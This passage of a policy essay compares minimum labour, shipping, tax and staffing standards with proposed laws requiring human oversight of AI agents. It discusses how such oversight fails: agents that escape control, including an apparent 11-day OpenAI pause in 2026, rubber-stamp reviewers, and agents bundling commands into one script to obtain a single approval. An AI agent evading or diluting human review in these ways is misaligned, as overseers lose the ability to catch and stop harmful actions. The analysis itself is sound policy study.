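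Scholars disagree about how much region mattered in the vote. Seltzer found that whether a district was in the North or the South had little influence once he accounted for its other features, such as the share of workers earning less than the new minimum. Fleck (2002), in *Democratic Opposition to the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, argues that southern Democrats opposed the Act partly because many low-wage southerners could not vote. On his account, some politicians who claimed to speak for southern workers in opposing the Act did not need those workers' votes.

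### Hosiery, lumber and tobacco

In *The Effects of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* (1997), Seltzer found that the minimum wage was binding in the southern seamless hosiery (stockings knitted as a tube) and lumber industries, but firms in the two industries reacted differently. Hosiery firms converted or replaced their old equipment. In his earlier dissertation, he found that the mills with the lowest wages did this most, replacing hand-operated machines with automatic ones.

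Employment at southern lumber firms fell relative to firms in the North and West. Total employment in southern lumber did not fall, because the government bought large amounts of wood for the war and the supply of timber changed. Many firms avoided the minimum altogether, some by breaking the law and others legally, by selling only within their own state. The size of the pay gap may explain part of this avoidance, because a firm that pays half the going rate has much more to gain from evasion than a cotton mill that pays 17% less.

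Enforcement was limited. In its first year the new Wage and Hour Division had 109 inspectors for about 250,000 workplaces, or one for every 2,300. Courts rarely imposed the maximum penalties, and the Division relied mostly on employers to pay back wages when inspectors found a violation.

Back pay alone is a poor deterrent. Suppose a sawmill paid 100 people 20 cents an hour instead of 25, for 44 hours a week. It would save $220 a week, or $11,440 a year, which was more than the largest fine for one conviction. If inspectors caught it and it only had to repay the $11,440, it would be no worse off than if it had obeyed. Workers could also sue for twice what they were owed, but cheating would still pay on average unless they won more than half the time. The shipping ban could hurt more, because customers might not wait for their lumber while a court decided, but it didn't stop the evasion Seltzer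 describes.

Tobacco is an unusual case. In his dissertation, Seltzer concluded that the minimum wage barely affected the industry, because low-paid labour was a small part of its costs and smokers kept buying. In *Monopsony and Minimum Wages*, he found that the minimum was heavily binding in plants that processed tobacco leaf, yet employment rose in a sample of firms in Virginia and North Carolina.

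His explanation is that these employers faced little competition for workers, which economists call monopsony. Suppose a plant pays 100 people 20 cents an hour and must offer 21 cents to attract one more. If it has to pay everyone the same, the extra worker costs it 21 cents plus a one-cent raise for each of the other 100, or $1.21 an hour, so the plant won't hire her even if her work is worth 30 cents an hour. With a minimum wage of 25 cents, the plant already pays everyone 25 cents, so she costs only 25 cents and the plant hires her. Seltzer found that the workers could not easily move to other jobs and earned less than their work was worth, as expected under monopsony.

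Wu finds larger job losses in manufacturing as a whole. In a 1939 survey, 63% of manufacturing workers who earned less than 30 cents an hour were in the Southeast. These low-wage workers made up 23% of manufacturing workers there and 3% in the Northeast. Using census data from 1937 and 1939, Wu finds that industries and states with more low-wage workers lost more jobs and paid out less in total wages after the Act took effect. Average pay rose sharply in many poor southern counties, but mainly because jobs fell faster than total wages.

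Wu's results support McReynolds, but they are preliminary. A severe recession between the two censuses may have hit low-wage industries harder for reasons unrelated to the Act. The wage and hour rules also began together, so their effects are hard to separate.

The minimum wage and the overtime rule each worked better because the other blocked the easiest way to avoid it. Employers could avoid the cost of overtime by cutting basic rates. A man who worked 50 hours at 50 cents an hour earned $25 a week. Under the 40-hour limit, his employer had to pay time and a half for the last ten hours, so he was owed 55 hours' pay for 50 hours' work. If the employer cut his basic rate to about 45.5 cents, he still earned $25 for the same 50 hours. The employer could not do this to a man on the minimum wage, because the law prohibited a lower rate. In *Hours of Work and the Fair Labor Standards Act* (1998),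 Costa compared wholesale firms, which the Act covered, with retail firms, which it did not. Employers did cut basic rates, though not enough to cancel out the overtime premium, and southern employers could cut them less because more of their workers were at the minimum. Hours therefore fell more in the South, but the shorter hours did not create more jobs.

### Farm workers, servants and Puerto Rico

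At first the Act covered only industries that employed about a fifth of the labour force, according to Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, a Labor Department history. So many legislators won exemptions for industries in their districts that one supporter suggested the Secretary of Labor report "whether anyone is subject to the bill". The Act excluded farms, shops and private households, which employed a large share of the country's low-paid workers, according to *The Economic Coverage of the Fair Labor Standards Act*, a statistical study of the Act's first months.

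Competition between states can explain only some of these exemptions. A housekeeper in Georgia doesn't compete with one in Ohio, so low pay for one doesn't threaten the other. But states did trade cotton, wheat and vegetables, and Congress still exempted the people who grew them and many who packed, ginned or canned them. *Farm Workers and the Fair Labor Standards Act* (Linder, 1987) calls the farm exclusion racial discrimination. Many farm workers in the South were Black, and southern legislators strongly influenced the bill.

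The exclusion also had an economic cost. Harold Knutson, a Republican congressman from Minnesota, warned that farmers would pay more for factory goods and lose their hired hands to better-paid jobs in town. Wu considers the opposite danger, that people who lost factory jobs would move back to farms, where the minimum wage didn't cover them and their work was often less productive. In Wu's model, manufacturing's share of employment in the Southeast falls by about 12% if firms can change their technology and by about 20% if they can't.

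In 1966 Congress extended the minimum wage to large farms, restaurants, nursing homes and other services. *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality* (Derenoncourt and Montialoux, 2021) studies this change using household survey data and more than 1,000 wage distributions from old government reports. The newly covered industries employed nearly a third of Black workers. Pay there rose sharply compared with industries that the Act already covered, and it rose almost twice as much for Black workers as for white ones. The paper estimates that the extension explains more than 20% of the fall in the racial earnings gap in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and it finds no overall loss of jobs.

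This result differs from the job losses that Wu finds for 1938, perhaps because restaurants don't lose customers to cheaper ones in other states, or because the economy was much stronger in the late 1960s than in 1938. Both studies compare industries that the law affected more with others that it affected less, so some other change in those industries could look like an effect of the law.

Some gaps in coverage closed slowly. Congress did not add most household workers until 1974, when it included a new finding that their employment "affects commerce". In 1987 Linder reported that only 44% of farm workers were entitled to the federal minimum wage.

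The mainland minimum was far above wages in Puerto Rico, so in 1940 Congress let special committees set lower rates there, industry by industry. The Senate was still listing the island's workers separately in August 1973, when it voted 63 to 28 for a bill that would have raised their pay in steps, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 355*. President Nixon vetoed the bill, and Puerto Rico reached the mainland minimum only in the early 1980s.

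A lower minimum wage probably saved jobs on the island, as southern congressmen had argued it would in their own region. But it also gave mainland firms a cheaper place to make goods for the American market. Clothing manufacturers opened factories there, though tax exemptions also attracted them.

### The floor since 2009

The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009, and inflation has reduced its value by about a third. Congress never linked it to prices, so its real value falls as prices rise unless Congress raises it.

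Many states have gone above the federal floor. *The Rise of American Minimum Wages, 1912-1968* (Fishback and Seltzer, 2020) reports that states filled some of the gaps in coverage after 1938 and set higher rates for women in some sectors in the 1940s and 1950s. Since 1981 a growing number have set general minimums well above the federal one. In 2019 about 60% of workers lived in such states, according to a passage from the later journal version reprinted by Job Market Monitor (2022). These states have evidently not felt forced by their neighbours to drop to the federal minimum. But many minimum wage jobs today are in shops, restaurants and care homes, which have to be near their customers, so raising pay for these jobs is less risky for a state than shortening the working week in cotton mills was for Massachusetts.

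Some states have loosened their child labour laws since 2021. In 2023 Arkansas stopped requiring children under 16 to get a state permit before they took a job. Iowa let 14- and 15-year-olds work until 9 p.m. during the school year, two hours later than federal rules allow. Staff shortages in both states explain the changes at least as well as competition with other states does.

The federal floor limits the effect of these laws, since most employers in Iowa must still send the children home by 7 p.m. But a restaurant that follows the state's rule may not know that it is breaking a federal one. Arkansas removed a check that federal law never required. The minimum age stayed the same, but inspectors lost an easy way to find out whether employers complied with it.

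### What carries over to AI agents

The shipping ban is the part of the Act that AI law could most usefully copy, because a similar ban could cover agents that developers test on their own servers, where lax state rules are most tempting. Congress regulated factories by controlling where their products could be shipped. A law could likewise ban the sale of any agent whose developer had not kept people on call during its tests. The developer would then gain nothing by moving the tests to another state, because it still could not sell the agent anywhere in the United States.

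Such a ban would not cover agents that a developer uses only inside the company, because they are never shipped. It would give developers a reason to be careful, but it would not otherwise help the victims of an agent that had already escaped. Inspectors also could not tell from a finished agent whether anyone had watched its tests, just as they could not tell from a piece of cloth whether a child had made it. They would need records, as they do for wages.

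The Act's record-keeping duty could carry over almost unchanged. Employers had to record each worker's hours, and a developer could log when a person was on duty, how many agents she watched and how long she took to answer an alert. Limits on these numbers would work much like the limit on weekly hours, and they would be easier to enforce than the open-ended duties in the EU's AI Act. But they would need regular revision, because a limit of ten agents per person might be lax today and far too strict in five years if agents become more reliable.

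Complaints would help less in enforcing standards for AI oversight than they did in enforcing the Act. The Wage and Hour Division received 32,802 complaints in its first year, which partly made up for its shortage of inspectors. Mill workers knew what they earned and complained because they wanted more. An overseer assigned too many agents also knows her own situation, but she may not complain if she welcomes an easy shift, and the people a failure would harm can't complain about her workload because they don't know she exists.

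Employers also adjust differently to a minimum wage than to a human review requirement. When a hosiery mill replaced hand-operated machines with automatic ones, some workers lost their jobs, but those who stayed got the legal wage, as the law intended. If a law makes human review more expensive, a vendor may automate the review. OpenAI and Anthropic have already automated much of it for their coding agents without such a law. Automated review may be an improvement if it catches more than a tired person does, but it would not provide the human judgement that the law was meant to secure.

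Hours are also easier to count than attention. A timesheet can show that a mill worker worked 44 hours, but an overseer who has been at her desk for eight hours may have stopped reading after one. Anthropic's paid testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session than early in it, a change that a timesheet would not have shown. A law can limit the length of an overseer's shift and the number of agents she watches, which should make it easier for her to pay attention, but it can't measure her attention.

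## Floors that cover less than the market

Congress left farms out of the Fair Labor Standards Act, so the old wages were still legal there. Most minimum standards have similar gaps, where a race to the bottom can continue. The race may relocate to another place, such as a state without the rule, or to a legal category that the rule leaves out, such as small firms.

Suppose a state requires developers of AI agents to have someone on call whenever their agents are running, and complying costs one developer $3 million a year. Running the agents from a neighbouring state without the rule would cost it an extra $1 million a year. The developer would save $2 million a year by leaving, provided its customers could still use the agents. If the state applied the rule to every agent used there, the developer would also lose its customers in that state, and leaving would pay only if those customers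 brought in less than $2 million a year in profit.

Qualifying for an exemption can be cheaper than relocating. If the rule exempts firms with low revenue, a developer might pay lawyers $200,000 to split it into two smaller companies that both sell the same agent.

When a minimum standard covers only part of the market, the race to reduce oversight moves to the uncovered part if moving costs firms less than complying and buyers can use what is sold there. This puts pressure on compliant firms only if those products compete with theirs. For example, a hobbyist's unsupervised agent that sorts holiday photos takes no business from a company whose agent pays invoices.

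### Ships that choose their country

A ship is subject to the safety, labour, pollution and other laws of the country whose flag it flies. This is an origin rule, but shipowners can choose the country, because Panama, Liberia and others will register a ship for a fee even if it has no other connection with them. Vuillemey (2020), in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, reports that these "flags of convenience" accounted for 30.4% of the world's merchant tonnage in 1980 and 55.1% in 2019. On a broader definition, their share of container ships rose from 19.6% to 82.3%.

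Both conditions for relocation hold here. Changing flags takes paperwork and a fee, and a Liberian ship can deliver the same containers to Rotterdam as a Dutch one. Owners switched flags more often when freight rates were low, which suggests they wanted to cut costs. Lower taxes also attract owners, so the figures don't only measure moves to avoid safety rules.

Shipowners also changed legal category. In 2020 about 90% of the companies registered as shipowners owned a single ship. If that ship spills its oil, the company that victims can sue may have no other assets. Vuillemey found that ships were more likely to pass to a new registered owner in the three months after port inspectors detained them.

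A country can inspect Liberian ships in its own ports, even though it can't change Liberian law. Canada and 26 European countries do this together under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Until 2011 each country aimed to inspect 25% of the ships that called at its ports. Since then the members have together aimed to inspect every ship that visits the region, every six months if it is high-risk and as rarely as every three years if it is low-risk. They also ban ships after repeated detentions. These bans last at least three months, according to the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen.

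Yang, Yang and Teixeira's *Comparative Analysis of the Impact of New Inspection Regime* found that inspectors detained ships in 4.68% of inspections from 2005 to 2010 and 3.59% from 2011 to 2018, under the new regime. The fall is encouraging because the regime concentrated on risky ships, which should have raised the rate. But this is a simple before-and-after comparison, and the rate had already dropped to 3.28% in 2010. Yang and colleagues think some owners had moved their worst ships elsewhere before the regime started. By 2025 the rate had risen to 4.18%, according to Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

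The report also ranks flags by their ships' records over three years. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detentions per inspection | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Port inspections made a flag's reputation valuable, though they did not bring ships back to their owners' national flags. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list, so Liberia and Panama have a commercial reason to keep the worst ships off their registers. Owners of substandard ships can still register them in Cameroon, but those ships are likely to be inspected often in Europe.

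Some of the race to the bottom moved again. Yang and colleagues report that some banned ships went to other parts of the world, and that some owners sent substandard ships to the region's southern ports, where they thought inspections were weaker. Ships that pass along the coast without stopping avoid port inspection. The Paris MoU also warns of a rise in false flags and fraudulent certificates.

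### A tax that other countries can collect

The global minimum tax discourages relocation by letting other governments collect the tax that a low-tax country gives up. Large multinationals are supposed to pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate. If a German group earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%, that country can collect the missing 10 through a domestic top-up tax (ignoring an allowance for local staff and buildings). If it doesn't, Germany can collect the 10 from the parent company, and if Germany doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. Whichever country collects it, the group pays 15, so it gains nothing from the 5% rate.

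The low-tax country also has little reason not to collect the money itself, because its low rate no longer attracts the group and another country will collect the 10 if it doesn't.

In January 2026 the 147 countries and jurisdictions negotiating through the OECD agreed to exempt some multinational groups from part of the global minimum tax. Groups based in a country with suitable minimum taxes of its own no longer owe the top-up taxes that the parent's country or third countries would collect, but they still owe domestic top-up taxes, according to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026). The United States was the only country to qualify at first, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). The exemption applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). Bloomberg Government's *‘Side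 by Side’ Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two’s Staying Power* (2026) points out that it does not cancel American groups' obligations for 2024 or 2025.

An American group in the example now pays 15 if the low-tax country has a domestic top-up tax. Without one, the group pays 5 there plus whatever the United States charges on its foreign income. This gives the low-tax country a reason not to introduce the top-up, since going without it may attract American groups. The country can't apply the top-up only to other groups, because the agreement recognises a domestic top-up only if it treats all groups alike.

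The exemption could therefore restart the race in countries without domestic top-ups, though how much depends on how strict the American taxes turn out to be. The OECD has promised to review by 2029 whether profits are moving to low-tax countries without top-ups, and whether groups are moving their legal headquarters to other countries, which is called inversion. An inversion could make a group American and therefore exempt.

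### Four gaps in rules for AI agents

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law counts affiliated companies' revenue together, so a developer can't avoid these duties by splitting into separate companies, as shipowners do.

A leading developer could stay below the computing threshold by training a smaller model, but it would probably lose customers to developers with stronger models. Better training methods are more likely to widen the gap in coverage. If training became twice as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A newcomer could then sell an equally good agent without having to follow the law, and compete directly with developers that must.

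Exempting small firms has a good justification when compliance is a fixed cost. A $2 million audit takes 0.4% of a developer's revenue if that revenue is $500 million, and 20% if it is $10 million. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects on these grounds to proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for mandatory audits and risk assessments. He argues that large labs can absorb such costs but makers of small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report his objection in *AI leaders beg*, along with safety advocates' reply that small models are risky too, especially if people can download and alter them.

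Sacks's objection is weaker for human supervision, because the cost of supervision depends mostly on use. If one person may watch at most ten agents, a firm with ten agents needs one overseer on each shift, and a firm with 1,000 needs 100. Computing power is also a poor guide to which agents need watching. An agent with the right passwords can delete a company's databases whether or not its model took 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that applied to any agent able to change customers' systems would cover more dangerous agents and fewer harmless ones than a computing threshold does.

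Floors can also miss agents that a developer uses only inside the company. SB 53 makes the largest developers report to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use, but it doesn't require anyone to supervise the agents. These agents affect competition because they help build the next product, so a floor that covered only agents on sale would leave part of the race untouched. It might also encourage a developer to keep its strongest agent for its own use. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already think their companies' most powerful internal models can't be released safely.

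Anyone can run an openly downloadable model on their own computers and remove its approval prompts, and the developer can't take the model back. Whether this keeps the race going depends on who downloads the model. A small booking company without engineers will probably keep buying a supervised agent, but a software company may be able to run a downloaded one at little cost. A vendor that has to supervise its own agent would then lose sales to the downloaded one.

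The easiest gap to exploit may be software that other companies build around a covered model. A start-up can pay a large developer for access to its model and sell a coding tool that never requires human approval. The tool competes directly with the developer's own agent, yet the start-up may fall below every threshold for coverage. The developer could prohibit such tools in its contracts, but it earns money from the start-up and may not look hard for violations.

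### Rules that follow the agent

A destination rule covers the agents that companies buy, and a sales ban like the one in the 1938 Act can extend it to how developers tested those agents. Port-style checks could make such a rule easier to enforce. Inspectors could examine the logs and stop controls of agents sold in their state, visit vendors with poor records more often and publish the results. Several states could share this work, as the Paris members do, so that vendors with good records wouldn't be inspected separately in each. But port inspectors apply international standards, and none exist for supervising agents. It is also easier to improve an agent's supervision temporarily for an inspection than to fix up a ship, since a vendor can put extra staff on duty that week.

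A state could instead require companies that use agents to meet certain conditions, such as having a trained person on call, regardless of who built the software. This would cover downloaded models and start-ups' tools, because the company running them is located in the state. If the conditions apply only to users, developers may do less themselves, as they do under a weak floor in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Such conditions also have little effect on users who intend harm.

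The tax solution is harder to apply to agent oversight. A state could in theory charge vendors from permissive places the amount they save by supervising their agents less, which would remove the gain from moving there. But tax authorities can calculate a tax shortfall from a company's accounts, while nobody outside a vendor knows how much it saves by reading its logs less carefully.

Agents that a developer uses internally need a rule that binds the developer. Amodei has proposed requiring a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. This would limit internal use directly, but it wouldn't establish who should watch the agents afterwards.

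### When a partial floor beats none

A floor that exempts some firms can still reduce harm if most customers stay with the firms it covers. Suppose a vendor has ten customers and its agents cause four accidents a year for each of them. A new rule cuts this to one, while an exempt rival's agents cause eight per customer. If nobody switches to the rival, accidents fall from 40 to 10. If two customers switch, the total is 8 + 16 = 24, still well below 40. The rule increases accidents only if five or more of the ten switch.

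The result depends on how careless the exempt rival is. If the rival caused only four accidents per customer, as the covered vendor did before the rule, the rule would help even if nine customers switched to the rival. The worst case is a floor that drives customers from a fairly careful firm to a reckless one. Regulators should therefore worry less about how many firms are exempt than about which exempt firms are gaining customers.

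The best argument for a partial floor is that the most dangerous race may involve only a few firms. If four large developers react only to each other's releases, a rule that binds those four could stop the race among them even if hundreds of small firms are exempt. Ports raised shipping standards in a similar way, without controlling the high seas, because most owners of large ships want to trade with Europe. The argument fails if the small firms catch up, or if one of the four is in a country that the rule doesn't reach.

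### The China objection

Opponents of American rules often argue that they would slow American developers while Chinese developers pulled ahead. A destination rule, which applies to any agent sold in the United States, largely answers this objection in the American market because Chinese vendors would have to meet the same standard. The objection is stronger in Brazil, where American and Chinese vendors would compete without the rule. It is strongest for agents that developers use for their own research, because any check that slows those agents could delay the next model.

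Abiri replies that a lead gained by deregulating doesn't last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, though his figures end in early 2025. This suggests that a few months of extra speed aren't worth permanently weaker rules. But a small gap can also support the opposite conclusion, since a country that is barely ahead has less room to slow down. Abiri's reply is strongest if a brief lead brings no lasting advantage, and some advocates of racing believe it could bring one.

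Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether the race is worth entering, because the United States might lose, the contest could lead to war, and people could lose control of whatever the winner built. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could itself start the race. They recommend that the United States improve safety on its own as well as through cooperation. Their judgement about China could become outdated quickly, and outsiders can't easily check what Chinese laboratories are doing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Such a pact would answer the objection more fully than an American law, provided that each side could verify the other's compliance.

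The size of the sacrifice also depends on which checks the floor requires. Requiring a person to approve every experiment could delay a laboratory by weeks. Keeping someone on call at night with the power to stop an escaped agent requires a salary but causes very little delay. Losing control of an agent can cause a longer delay than that, as it did in September 2026, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

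## Floors that measure the wrong thing

A minimum standard can apply to every firm in a market and still leave out part of what makes oversight work. Inspectors can count reviewers and approvals more easily than they can judge how carefully a reviewer reads, so firms can still compete by having reviewers read less carefully.

### Paying for part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied the same problem in wages. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* models workers whose jobs have several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. If a factory pays by the piece and can't easily judge quality, a worker can earn more for the same total effort by making more pieces and checking them less. The factory then gets more pieces of worse quality. If it finds a way to guarantee quality, she may skimp on looking after the machine.

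Holmstrom and Milgrom's main illustration was the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity and writing in favour of the basic skills the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her classes answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own rating.

In the model, a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure part of the job well. A worker on a fixed wage loses nothing by doing the unmeasured part well. More generally, the harder it is to measure the rest of a job, the weaker the reward for the measurable part should be.

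A fine for missing a legal minimum works like a piece rate, because it gives a firm a reason to do the part of oversight that is measured. But the advice to weaken the reward applies less well to legal minimums. An employer that pays a fixed wage can still ask for good work and dismiss people who don't do it, whereas a legislature that drops its minimum leaves the level of oversight to competition, which may push it lower than a badly measured minimum would have.

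### One reviewer and 2,400 actions

Suppose the law requires a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. A company has one reviewer, who works 480 minutes a day and costs $480. As the company gives its agents more work, she has less time for each action.

| Actions per day | Time per action with one reviewer | Reviewers needed to keep 8 minutes per action | Daily cost of keeping 8 minutes |
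|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 minutes | 1 | $480 |
| 240 | 2 minutes | 4 | $1,920 |
| 2,400 | 12 seconds | 40 | $19,200 |

A company that has one reviewer for 2,400 actions a day complies with the law as fully as a rival with 40, and it spends $18,720 a day less. Customers can't see the difference, so the more careful company has a strong reason to cut its reviewers too. The single reviewer's 12 seconds per action may even look reasonable on paper, because participants in Yan's experiment took less time.

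Lawmakers could respond with a minimum time per action, but the reviewer could leave each prompt open while she answered her email. They could limit each reviewer to 60 actions a day, but the company could have its agents combine 40 commands into one script and ask for a single approval. Each new rule would stop one way of saving money and make another way more attractive.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies that don't require better measurement. An employer can stop rewarding competing tasks, which here would mean never paying reviewers by the number of actions they clear. It can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure ones in another. A company could give routine approvals to one person, or to an automated check, and have someone else investigate unusual actions with no speed target. A law could require the first remedy fairly easily, because pay schemes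 leave records.

### Nursing homes

Several American states require nursing homes to provide a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) studied changes to these rules in California and Ohio. According to the trade publication McKnight's, the study used more than 45,000 yearly records of individual homes from 1996 to 2006 and compared the two states with others that had no minimum.

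The rules raised total nursing hours per resident by 5% on average. But they counted an hour from a registered nurse the same as an hour from an aide, and they didn't cover support staff. Nursing homes ended up with fewer professional nurses relative to aides and fewer support staff.

A minimum for total staff hours can tempt a home to replace nurses with aides. In a made-up example, a home has 60 nurse hours a day at $45 an hour and 240 aide hours at $20, and a new rule requires 320 hours in total. Adding 20 aide hours would cost $400 a day. Cutting 10 nurse hours and adding 30 aide hours would also meet the rule, but would add only $150 a day to what the home spends now.

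Residents still gained overall. Chen and Grabowski found that inspectors cited homes for fewer severe deficiencies and that certain health conditions requiring intensive nursing improved. This is good evidence that a crude minimum can help even when firms cut what it doesn't cover. The extra hours were probably useful because an aide with more time can wash and feed more residents, whereas an extra reviewer who approves everything without reading adds much less.

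Newer studies also find that homes mostly add cheaper staff. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, examined California's 2018 decision to raise its minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours and require at least 2.4 of them to come from aides. Compared with neighbouring states, total hours rose by 4.8%, and aides supplied about four-fifths of the increase. Only about 70% of homes met the new minimum for aides, while 90% met the minimum for total hours.

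A state can also weaken a staffing minimum without lowering the total. Florida used to require nursing homes to provide 3.6 hours of direct care per resident per day, including 2.5 from aides and one from a licensed nurse. In 2022 it cut the aides' share to two hours and let other staff, such as feeding assistants, supply the remaining 0.6 (Peterson and Jester, 2025, *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes*). The total is still 3.6 hours, so a comparison of state totals would miss the change. A government that wanted to attract developers of AI agents could similarly keep a rule of one overseer for every ten agents but let an untrained person, or a second agent, count as the overseer.

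A 2026 study by Rachel Werner and colleagues found that state staffing minimums did not force nursing homes to close, although operators have long said they would. The study followed nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states over 14 years, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The minimums raised staffing, again mostly among practical nurses and aides. Labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year per home, while net revenue from patients rose by about $546,000. Werner called the extra revenue a bit of a mystery and suggested that states may have raised the daily rates they pay. If so, homes may have been able to afford the minimums only because the states covered the cost. The Biden administration adopted a federal minimum of 3.48 hours in 2024, but it never took effect. Congress postponed it for ten years, and the Trump administration then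 moved to repeal it.

### Child care

Child care centres responded differently. Hotz and Xiao (2011, *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*) studied state rules such as the minimum number of staff per infant and the education required of a centre's director. They followed individual centres and local markets over time, so they could separate the effect of a rule from lasting differences between states and from nationwide trends.

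Stricter rules reduced the number of centres, especially in lower-income areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in higher-income ones. Better-off families gained the most, and some poorer families lost a nearby centre. Only nine states changed their staffing ratios during the ten years studied, so the findings on ratios may depend heavily on a few states.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why stricter staffing ratios led to the loss of centres. If parents pay $300 a week per infant, a carer who looks after four infants brings in $1,200, and one limited to three brings in $900. The centre can charge more, which parents in a poor area may not be able to afford, or pay its carers less. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that lower pay may attract worse carers, and that centres may also spend less on buildings or support staff. This is an argument rather than a finding,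 and Hotz and Xiao's result suggests that quality rose anyway, at least in the centres that stayed open.

Nursing homes may have stayed in business under minimum staffing rules because public programmes pay for much of their residents' care, while many parents pay for child care themselves. If so, a rule on the number of overseers per agent would work more like the rules on child care, since customers would have to pay for the overseers. A bank would get better-supervised agents, but a small charity might go without agents or download a free model and run it unsupervised.

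### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires audits and disclosure rather than supervision. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish the results and notify the candidates. Employers can avoid the law by saying that people make the decisions.

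The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. If two employers ranked candidates with the same software, one could avoid the audit that the other needs by saying that its managers give the score no more weight than the interview.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on compliance in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found published audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

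These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used them in ways that fell outside the definition, sent notices only by email, or made the audit too hard for the students to find. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company published an audit along with a statement that its tool was not covered. An outsider can't check such claims, because they depend on how much weight a manager privately gives to a score.

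The published audits look suspiciously good. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups, so a tool that selects 50% of men and 35% of women has a ratio of 0.7. American employers try to stay above 0.8, a rule of thumb in discrimination cases, and only 9 of the 386 published ratios were lower. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers withhold audits because breaking the city's law could cost them at most $547,500 a year in theory, while a bad audit could help someone win a larger discrimination case. Gerchick et al. (2025) could find 44 published audit reports as of early November 2024.

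The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached it.

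If the state auditors were right, the department caught at most about 6% of the problems in the material it reviewed. At that rate, a fine would have to be 17 times what an employer saves by breaking the rule to deter violations. After accounting for the chance of being caught, a year of maximum fines would cost an employer about $32,000 on average, assuming the department reviewed the employer's audit at all. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Demonstrations should make it harder for an employer to misdescribe how it uses a score.

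Laws on human oversight can have the same weakness. If a law exempts decisions in which a person takes part, the easiest way to avoid its requirements is to add a person who takes part in name only. California's SB 947 requires someone to corroborate a dismissal when the employer relied mainly on an automated system, so an employer can avoid this review by claiming that the system was one factor among several. A rule that applied whenever a system recommended dismissal would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover many decisions that a manager had properly considered.

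### Counting people, testing them, or making firms pay

A government has at least three ways to set a minimum for human oversight.

| Design | What the firm must do | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people | Employ one overseer for every ten agents | Salaries, which rise with the number of agents | The overseers may not be paying attention |
| Planted errors | Show that overseers catch, say, 16 of 20 | Writing realistic errors, and time spent reviewing them | The firm may choose easy errors or warn its staff |
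| Liability for outcomes | Pay for any damage its agents do | Lawsuits and compensation after an accident | Victims may not know whom to sue, or the firm may be unable to pay |

A minimum headcount is the easiest standard to enforce, and it works best when a person's presence is useful by itself. The nursing studies suggest that it can be worthwhile even if firms cut other things. It works least well when overseers mostly approve what the machine proposes. The World Economic Forum cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though the information they needed to catch the problem was available. It argues that the law should require reviewers to show they can override a system, not just to be present.

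The firm or an inspector could test one part of that ability by planting harmful actions in the reviewer's normal queue, with the agent's real permissions disconnected, and recording how many she stopped. Anthropic ran a similar experiment with paid testers. At the rates it found, a reviewer would stop about three of 20 dangerous commands early in a session and one of 20 late in it, which counting reviewers would not reveal.

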